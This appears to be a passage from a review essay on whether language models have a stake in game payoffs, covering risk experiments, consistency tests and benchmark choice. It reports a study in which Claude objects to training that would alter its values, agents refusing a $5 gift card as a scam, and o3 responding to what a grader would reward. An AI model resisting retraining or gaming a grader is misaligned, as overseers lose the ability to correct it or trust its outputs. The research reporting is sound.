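Mikaelson and colleagues also compared older and newer models from seven families and found that the newer ones were usually closer to maximizing expected value and were less affected by the scenario. The scenario changed the certainty equivalent in 65 of 131 usable cases among the older models and in 43 of 141 among the newer ones. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models using the 20-token gamble, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

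To find out why, the researchers had two other language models classify the explanations for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Older models had usually worked out the expected value correctly but let the details of the scenario outweigh it. Newer models more often calculated it and acted on it. The change was largest for GPT, where the share of answers that stated an expected value rose from 54 percent for GPT-4o to 94 percent for GPT-5.6. When these models chose the option with the higher expected value, the share of answers that never discussed the scenario rose from 35 to 93 percent.

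A model that chooses by arithmetic can look like an ideal economic agent without having any stake in the payoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't always choose this way, though. When asked to invest teachers' pensions, it was strongly risk-averse, and its explanation mentioned the teachers' security in retirement. The teachers and the GPU cores were both fictional, so disbelief alone doesn't explain why the model ignored the cores. It may have been cautious with the pensions simply because it had learned that pension managers should be careful.

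The models also became more cautious as the sums grew. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued a gamble at about 5 percent below its average payoff when that average was $10, and about 15 percent below when it was $10 million. Over the same range, Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 percent below, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8 percent. In Holt and Laury's experiments, people became more cautious when large payoffs were real but not when they were hypothetical, so the models reacted to hypothetical sums as people react to real ones. The models could have done so without having a stake in the money. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that they may have copied the human pattern from their training text, or that post-training may have made them more careful in serious decisions.

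Claude Opus 5.5 took the same tests but refused so often that the researchers left it out of the analysis. It refused every gamble over tokens of its own, even when the tokens had no use. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons.

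### Compensation for Claude

A delivered consequence is one that the experimenters actually carry out. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported an experiment in which researchers offered Claude 3 Opus money and honored the offer. Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, decided how to spend the money after asking the model.

The experiment used fictional scenarios in which Anthropic was training Claude toward an aim that conflicted with Claude's values. In one condition, the prompt let Claude object instead of following instructions. Another condition added that Anthropic would not train on the conversation and would send Claude's reasons to the model welfare lead, who could act on them. A further condition added a promise of at least $2,000 to spend on Claude's interests.

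| What the prompt offered | Objections, first scenario | Objections, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to object | 85% | 75% |
| The same, plus no training and a hearing from the welfare lead | 94% | 92% |
| The same, plus at least $2,000 | Little further change | Little further change |

When the researchers removed the conflict from the prompt, Claude objected in only 0.5 percent of cases, so it wasn't objecting merely because the prompt allowed it. Because the paid condition differs from the first condition in several ways, the effect of the money has to be measured against the middle condition. The money made little difference in that comparison.

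Greenblatt suggests that Claude may have considered $2,000 too little, or may not care much about resources. A small sum could even have made the offer less attractive, if Claude saw it as a sign that the company didn't take its preferences seriously. Claude also already objected 94 and 92 percent of the time without the money, so a payment could have raised those rates by at most 6 and 8 percentage points.

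The terms weakened the incentive further. If several copies of Claude objected, each would add half as much to the budget as the one before, up to a total of $4,000. The first objection was worth $2,000, the second $1,000 and the tenth about $4. A copy that expected many others to object had almost no financial reason to join them, no matter how much it wanted the money or trusted the promise.

Fish reviewed a sample of the objections and held follow-up conversations in seven cases. Claude mostly asked for money to go to ethical AI development or to causes connected with the requests it had objected to. Fish donated $2,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, $1,500 to a fund for animal charities and $500 to a fund for global development. In one conversation, Claude said that it had no interests or needs that required a budget.

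These donations meet the condition of delivery, but they could not have influenced Claude's choices, because Claude had to decide before anyone paid and nothing in the prompt let it check the promise. Some of the prompts also contained false statements about training, so a model that recognized the scenario as fictional had reason to doubt the money too. Greenblatt mainly wanted to set a precedent for dealing honestly with AI systems. If later models learn in training that researchers kept such promises, they could be more likely to believe similar offers, but this experiment doesn't test that.

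### Five dollars to spend

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave AI agents a prepaid $5 card. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as browsing the web, through software. The paper is a tongue-in-cheek contribution to SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the money was real. The prompt presented the card as a thank-you gift and asked the agent to spend it online however it liked.

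Seven of the eleven agents refused, one stalled and three donated the money to charity. The MiniMax model treated the card as stolen and the message as a scam. One version of OpenAI's Codex handled the message as a security incident and advised the researchers to freeze the card, but offered to help them spend a fictional $5. Claude Code, which was running in the folder containing the draft paper, correctly identified that it was in a study, wrongly guessed that the study was about manipulation, and declined.

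Some of these agents doubted that the gift was genuine, so their refusals are poor evidence about whether they wanted money. Claude Code also said that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases, while Grok said that it couldn't use credit cards. An agent trained never to enter card numbers will refuse $5 whether or not it wants the money.

The donations are hard to interpret as well. A ChatGPT agent made two of them. When it had its memory of the account holder, it gave to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends digital rights, and explained that this suited the user's work in cybersecurity. Without that memory, it chose Doctors Without Borders. The third donation went to the Wikimedia Foundation, after Codex had asked the researchers to complete the payment themselves.

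None of the three agents bought anything for itself, which Cesarano and colleagues half-seriously take as a sign of good values. But the prompt required the agents to spend the money, and a donation is an easy way to do that because it needs no delivery address and is unlikely to offend anyone. Each agent had only one attempt per setting, so even the difference between the two ChatGPT donations could be chance.

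The experiment was also not designed to test an incentive. The agents received the card before doing anything, so the money didn't depend on their performance and was not salient in Smith's terms.

### Computing power as payment

A model can use computing power immediately, unlike money. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive for an AI agent should be a resource or permission that the agent can use, and that it should depend on checked results. This rules out bonuses that a prompt merely describes and bonuses for work that only the agent has judged successful.

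Su tested two models on 60 tasks with checkable answers, in 240 total runs. Wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success. When the system instead allocated more resources, such as a stronger model or more time to reason, success on the hardest group of tasks rose from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost.

The resources were real and they changed the results, but this doesn't show that the model wanted them. A bookkeeper who gets a calculator makes fewer mistakes, whether or not the calculator was a reward. An incentive effect would require the agent to work differently on one task because success would earn it resources for the next. Su studies such arrangements, but in a simulation where the programmer specifies how the agent responds to incentives. The simulation can show what would follow if agents responded that way, but not whether language models do.

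Computing power still has an advantage over a donation as a payoff, because an agent can notice receiving it. An agent that earned extra reasoning time in one round and used it in the next would have evidence that the experimenter keeps promises before making its later choices. Researchers would need to compare those choices with those of an agent that received the same extra time regardless of its performance. Otherwise they couldn't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the added capability.

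### The missing comparison

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given a language model the same task with real and with hypothetical money. Greenblatt compared an offer of money that was honored with no offer, and Cesarano and colleagues had no hypothetical condition. Su compared wording with resources, but this changed what the model could do as well as what it might gain.

The experiments that come closest to giving a model something at stake change only the wording of the prompt. Belotti and colleagues promised fifty cents per correct answer in some prompts but gave no rewards. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score for the consistency of its choices about risk by 0.004 (the maximum score is 1). The change was statistically significant but too small to matter, and nobody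 paid the model in either condition.

In a proper comparison of real and hypothetical payoffs, the model would have to be able to tell which it was being offered, so researchers could not simply use one prompt and pay for half of the answers. The paid group would need evidence of payment, such as access to an account where earlier earnings had arrived, and the other group would need to know that its points were hypothetical. A third group could be given a forged record of payments. If the forged record had the same effect as the real evidence, that would show that the evidence worked only by changing the model's beliefs. However, researchers who want models to trust later offers would have a reason not to use forgeries.

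### Payoffs as training rewards

Researchers can also use the payoffs from a game to train a model. The payoffs then certainly have a consequence, because the training program changes the model after it plays. This happens whether or not the model believes anything about the payoffs or wants them.

Suppose the adjustable number s in the earlier toy model now sets the probability p of cooperating in the usual matrix, with a partner who cooperates half the time. Cooperating again earns the model 1.5 points on average, and defecting 3. If the reward is the model's own points and the step size is 1, REINFORCE changes s by an average of

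p(1 − p) × (1.5 − 3).

At the start, s is 0 and p is 50 percent, so the average change in s is −0.375, which lowers p to about 41 percent. A second average step lowers it to about 32 percent. If the reward is instead the sum of both players' points, cooperating earns 5.5 and defecting earns 3.5. The first average step then raises p to 62 percent, and the second raises it to 73 percent.

Training on the same game produces a selfish or a cooperative player, depending on which number the developers use as the reward. Neither player receives any points, and each keeps its tendency after training, even if it is told in a later prompt that the points are worthless.

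Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language models in this way on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They designed a utilitarian reward, based on the consequences of play, and a deontological reward, based on whether an action breaks a rule. They found that a model that had learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it through further training with a moral reward.

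A model that defects after training may have acquired a habit of defecting, like the term n in the earlier utility formula, or it may have learned to choose whichever action earns it more points. Its choices in one game don't show which it has learned. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the model in a game where cooperating earns more, since only a model with the habit would still defect.

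Tennant and colleagues report that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games with payoff matrices, which suggests that the models learned more than a response to one prompt. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how far the strategies generalize, because the training and test games were similar and the training was long. A fairly narrow habit could still produce good results in games this similar.

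Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of optimal choices instead of rewards, which changed its play substantially. They also tested how the original model reacted to larger stated sums in a set of sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, where one player moves first. Raising the value of a point from $50 to $5,000 changed the average rates of the model's choices by at most 4 percentage points.

Training could also give a model something at stake if it cares about how it will change. Fish reviewed the compensation experiment and found that Claude often objected most strongly to the possibility that further training would alter its values. Some prompts said that Anthropic would use objections to train Claude not to object, but Greenblatt found that this made surprisingly little difference to its behavior. Claude may have already assumed this, or it may have objected on principle without weighing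 the consequences. The threat was also false, since the researchers trained no model on its answers.

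## Whether payoff maximization is the right benchmark

If nobody will pay a model its points, the model may have no reason to collect them. A researcher who counts its cooperative moves as mistakes is then holding it to a goal it doesn't have. In steps, the argument is:

1. Game theory predicts payoff-maximizing play only if the stated payoffs represent the player's utility.
2. They represent the player's utility only if the player has a stake in them.
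3. A prompted model has no stake in them.
4. Its departures from payoff-maximizing play are therefore not errors.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that payoffs can't represent a model's utility unless the model has a stake in them. But rejecting that claim doesn't imply that every departure from payoff maximization is an error.

### When theory predicts payoff-maximizing play

The opening premise is close to Weibull's objection, but slightly too strong. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the stated payoffs leave out something that matters to a player who cares about the partner's points, but defecting is still dominant if the player gives those points a weight of less than 1/4. Theory only requires that the action with the highest expected stated payoff is also the one the player likes best. A model that always defects may therefore still care a little about its partner.

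Risk makes this requirement harder to meet. Suppose a proposer with $10 thinks that an offer of $1 has a 60 percent chance of being accepted and that an offer of $5 is certain to be accepted. The low offer earns the proposer $5.40 on average and the equal split earns $5, so the low offer maximizes the expected payoff. But if the proposer's utility is the square root of the money they keep, the low offer has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and the equal split has a utility of √5, or about 2.24. This proposer therefore splits the money equally despite caring only about their own share. The premise holds under the weaker requirement.

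### Earning for someone else

A fund manager on a fixed salary doesn't share in her client's profits, but she still makes a mistake if she passes over an investment with a higher return and no more risk. Keeping her job is only her reason for adopting the client's goal, and someone who manages a friend's savings as a favor has to meet the same standard. In Smith's laboratory, payment gave participants a goal that the experimenter knew. An instruction can do the same for a model if the model follows it.

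The instruction also has to be complete. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that people who delegate decisions can't state their preferences for every case in advance. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios and answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They then fitted the models' choices to the formula

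value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of risk) and β is the strength of the aversion to risk. A player with β = 0 maximizes the expected return. All 12 models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

Differences of this size can change which portfolio a model chooses. Suppose one portfolio has a 5 percent return and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a 10 percent return and a standard deviation of 30. The safer one is worth 5 − 125β and the riskier one 10 − 1,000β, so the riskier one is better if β is below about 0.0057. By these estimates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (β = 0.005) would take the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o (β = 0.007) the safer one. We can't call either choice a mistake until we know how the client feels about risk, and scoring only the expected return assumes that the client doesn't mind risk.

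Buchanan and Foster also trained a small Llama model to have a particular β. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, its choices on new portfolios gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They say that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, which is inconsistent with their standard errors, but the misses are small. The model's choices closely matched a utility function they had picked, even though the training gave it no share in anyone's returns. This is strong evidence that a player can act on a utility function without having a stake.

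### Utility as a summary of choices

Another objection to the second premise comes from revealed preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this approach to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. On this view, utility only summarizes consistent choices and is not a motive behind them. If a model always picks the higher stated payoff, the stated payoffs represent its utility, and there is no further question about whether it has a stake.

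The usual test of consistency is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It applies to a series of rounds in which a player spends a budget on a bundle of goods at changing prices. Let x_t be the bundle chosen in round t and p_t the prices in that round. The choice reveals a preference for x_t over another bundle x_s if the player could have afforded x_s:

p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t.

GARP forbids contradictory choices. If a player's choices reveal a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or through a chain of other bundles, the player must never have chosen x_s in a round when x_t cost strictly less. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), economists rely on GARP because Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy it if and only if they all maximize some utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

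Two rounds are enough to violate GARP. In each, a player divides 100 points between accounts A and B, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. Each point adds $1 to A or $0.50 to B in round 1, and $0.50 to A or $1 to B in round 2. Suppose the player chooses $20 in A and $40 in B in round 1, then $40 in A and $20 in B in round 2. In round 1, the player could have had $40 in A and $20 in B for only 80 points and used the other 20 to add to both accounts, so the choice reveals a strict preference for $20 in A and $40 in B. By the same reasoning, the round 2 choice reveals the opposite preference, which GARP rules out.

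The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violation is. A bundle counts as rejected only if it cost no more than a share e of the budget, and the CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here each rejected bundle cost 80 of the 100 points, so the CCEI is 0.8. A CCEI of 1 means the choices are consistent, except in rare cases where a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget.

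| Rule for dividing the points | Round 1 (A, B) | Round 2 (A, B) | Expected payoff per round | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the account with the higher return | $100, $0 | $0, $100 | $50 | 1 |
| 50 in each account | $50, $25 | $25, $50 | $37.50 | 1 |
| The same number of dollars in each account | $33, $33 | $33, $33 | $33 | 1 |
| 80 in the account with the lower return | $20, $40 | $40, $20 | $30 | 0.8 |
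| All in the account with the lower return | $0, $50 | $50, $0 | $25 | 0.5 |

Only the first player maximizes the expected payoff, but the next two are just as consistent. A player who wanted as little money as possible would follow the last rule every time. This preference is also stable, but it gets the lowest score because GARP, like Smith's condition of nonsatiation, assumes that more is better.

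### Consistency in models that nobody pays

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yao and colleagues gave four models 25 rounds of this kind and repeated the set 100 times. In the risk task, the models divided points between two assets, one of which would pay out. In the sharing task, they divided points between themselves and another player. The prompt explained that one round, chosen at random, would determine the payoff, but nobody paid the models.

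| | Risk | Sharing | Risk, all 25 rounds in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.739 |
| People, averages in earlier studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 | |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek were more consistent than people usually are, without any pay. Removing the payment rule lowered GPT-4o's score on the risk task by only 0.004. The new prompt also replaced the instruction to "maximize your payoff" with a request for the solutions "that you like most", so it removed the goal along with the payment. Neither seems to have been necessary for consistency. But the CCEI can't show whether the models followed the same rule afterwards, because a model that switched from the first rule in the earlier table to the third would score 1 both times.

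Wang and colleagues also multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000. Qwen's score on the risk task fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802, the last about the same as the contradictory player's score in the example. On the sharing task, it fell to 0.935 at the largest scale. A change in preferences doesn't explain this, because a player might become more cautious when the sums are larger, but its 25 choices at any one scale should still be consistent with one another. Qwen is a small model and may handle large numbers badly.

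The format may also partly explain the high scores. In the main version, each prompt contained the earlier rounds and the model's own answers, so the model could work out its previous rule and repeat it. Answering all 25 rounds at once made the two small models much less consistent. Running each round in a separate conversation would more strictly test whether a model applies the same preference to each choice.

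These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and results from newer tests are more mixed. Buchanan and Foster ran theirs in June 2026, though some of the models they tested were older. All 12 models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. When they compared three portfolios in pairs, their choices formed a consistent ranking 86 to 100 percent of the time. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, 0.122 would mean that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other had changed by a factor of about 15.

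Consistency also varies by subject. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12.

### What the consistent models maximize

A high CCEI shows that a model's choices fit some utility function, but that function need not be the stated payoff. Andrews makes the same point about training, where a consistent model can still have a terrible objective. In the study by Wang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o scored almost 1 for consistency in the sharing task, but in a separate part of the study it gave away exactly $50 of $100 in all 100 dictator games.

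Models that reason before they answer may be closer to maximizing the payoff itself. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models follow the standard axioms of expected utility more closely. Without explicit instructions, the reasoning models tended to maximize their expected gains. A small Qwen3 model, for instance, switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Newer models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study also calculated expected values more often and acted on them.

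This evidence is mostly about gambles that affect nobody else. Even in these gambles, Qwen3 strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones when the prompt presented the options as equally good. In games with another player, a consistent model may still give weight to that player's points. Reasoning can also change which utility function fits the model's choices, so preferences measured with reasoning off may not predict what the model will do with reasoning on.

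Revealed preference therefore refutes the second premise but supports much of the conclusion. If a model consistently gives away half, the stated payoff isn't its utility, and giving away half isn't an error. Only choices that contradict each other would be errors. The fund manager differs because she was assigned a goal, and consistently ignoring it would make her performance worse. So whether departing from payoff maximization is an error depends on whether the prompt gave the model a goal, not on whether the model had a stake.

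### Whether a prompted model has a stake

Nobody delivers the points in an ordinary prompt experiment, but a model could still treat some consequence as real and care about it. There is little evidence of this for payoffs that go to the model itself. Promised tips, the $2,000 offered to Claude, and tokens said to buy computing power each had a small effect or no clear effect.

Consequences for others had clearer effects. For example, the models that Betley and colleagues tested changed their estimates to send money to a good cause. A model's choices might therefore depend on its partner's points but not on its own. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied responded to what they believed a grader would reward. The choices of such a model could also depend on how it expects someone to score its move, even if the points themselves have no effect.

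The evidence supports the narrower premise that nobody has shown a prompted model to have a stake in its stated payoff. Researchers who treat an uninstructed model's cooperation as an error would need to show that the model has such a stake. A model instructed to maximize its payoff still makes an error if it doesn't follow the instruction. If an uninstructed model with no stake isn't wrong to cooperate, it also shouldn't get credit for defecting.

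### Choosing a benchmark for the purpose

Payoff-maximizing play is the right standard for some studies and the wrong one for others. The table matches each purpose with a suitable comparison.

| Purpose | What the prompt should specify | What to compare the choices with |
|---|---|---|
| Measure strategic skill | The goal of maximizing one's own stated payoff, and who the other players are | The best response to how those players actually behave |
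| Serve a user | The user's goals, including their attitude to risk and to the other players | The choice the user would want |
| Imitate people | Which people, and whether they were paid | The full range of those people's choices |
| Study the model's own dispositions | The payoffs, but no goal | The model's choices in the same game under other descriptions |

As a standard for strategic skill, equilibrium play can be a poor substitute for the best response to how people actually play. In ultimatum games, GPT-5 mini made low offers that people would have refused, so it lost much of what it could have earned. A skill score measured on payoff matrices may also not carry over to ordinary situations. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium play rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models,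 and the share of choices that were best for everyone combined fell by 10.6 points. Seeing the numbers seems to make models treat the situation as a game theory problem.

When a model serves a user, consistent preferences have practical value even if the model has no stake in the outcome. Buchanan and Foster warn that if a model's preferences are circular, another party can offer it a series of trades that takes money from the user each time the cycle repeats.

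To imitate people, a model must match the spread of their answers as well as the average. Wang and colleagues drew one answer at random from a model and one from a person, then compared how common each was among people. GPT-4o passed this test in every game. But a model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose this comparison, even though its answers don't vary at all. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers averaged about 5 percent of the possible range, compared with 23 percent for people.

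### The same payoffs in different words

If a study is about a model's own dispositions, no single choice is wrong, so the researcher has to check whether the model's choices are stable. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose doing this before companies deploy models in markets and organizations. The model would play economic games with varying payoffs, roles and beliefs. An evaluator would estimate its preferences and check whether its choices stay the same when a game is described differently but the payoffs are equivalent.

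Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two descriptions of a game equivalent if each action in one corresponds to exactly one action in the other, and corresponding combinations of actions give every player the same payoffs. Their stability score is 1 if the model chooses actions at the same rates under both descriptions and 0 if the choices don't overlap at all. They illustrate the score with data they read off an earlier study's charts. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 Prisoner's Dilemmas set in a business meeting and in about 296 of 300 set in a conversation between friends. By their formula, that gives a stability score of about 0.05.

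GPT-4 may still have had preferences. Someone who is generous to friends and drives a hard bargain at work is being consistent, because the relationship is one of the things they care about. In Weibull's terms, the two stories can share a protocol and still be different games. A fairer test is to change only details that carry no information about who gains or loses, such as by renaming the actions or writing $3 as 300 cents. Multiplying all payoffs, as Han and colleagues did, is less suitable when the payoffs are sums of money, because a player could reasonably respond to larger stakes.

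A model that always splits equally without reading the payoffs would get a perfect score for stability. Chen and colleagues therefore also look for choices that stay the same when the payoffs change in ways that should matter. They report that GPT-4o was "strikingly insensitive" to such changes in three games with six sets of payoffs each. They suggest testing models on payoffs and settings they have not seen, in case a company has trained its model to recognize famous games and play them fairly.

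They also require that the estimated preferences predict behavior in new situations. GPT-4o shows how demanding this is. Chen and colleagues estimate its dislike of having more than the other player at 0.67, well above the human figure of 0.24. They estimate its dislike of having less at 0.18, close to the human 0.16. If a point of disadvantage costs 0.18 points of utility, an offer of $1 out of $100 is worth

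1 − 0.18 × 98 = −16.6.

Refusing is worth 0, so the model should refuse any offer below about $13. But GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 in all 100 ultimatum games that Wang and colleagues ran. The prompts differed, the versions of GPT-4o may have differed too, and the full formula contains another term, though Chen and colleagues estimate it at close to zero. Still, if the preference belongs to the model and not to one set of prompts, it should have predicted these choices better.

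### What a study should report

Readers can't tell which benchmark applies unless a study reports what the model was told about the payoffs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 studies from prominent journals and conferences. Four included a hypothetical incentive, six did not, and two included one for only some tasks or conditions. The six without an incentive mostly posed reasoning problems with right answers, where the goal is clear anyway. The four that included an incentive studied economic choices, where the goal is usually unclear without one.

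Wang and colleagues recommend including the usual payment rule so that researchers can compare models with people. That is sensible when a model is meant to imitate people, but the rule doesn't give a model a paid participant's reason to earn money. A study should report at least the four things shown here for three of this section's experiments.

| | Wang and colleagues, risk task | The same task without the payment rule | Buchanan and Foster |
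|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | "Maximize your payoff" | Solutions "that you like most" | The portfolio "you prefer" |
| Beneficiary | The model, acting as a human | The model, acting as a human | The model, addressed as the portfolio's owner |
| Payoff scale | Dollars, also multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000 | Dollars | Percentages of an unstated sum |
| Delivery | None | None | None reported |

The first two experiments differ in their goals as well as in the payment rule. Researchers should quote the exact sentence that states the goal, because "maximize your payoff" and "act as a human" can require different choices. They should also give the units of the payoff scale and say whether both players' payoffs changed or only one's. If they deliver anything, they should report what it was, who received it and what evidence of it the model had before it chose.
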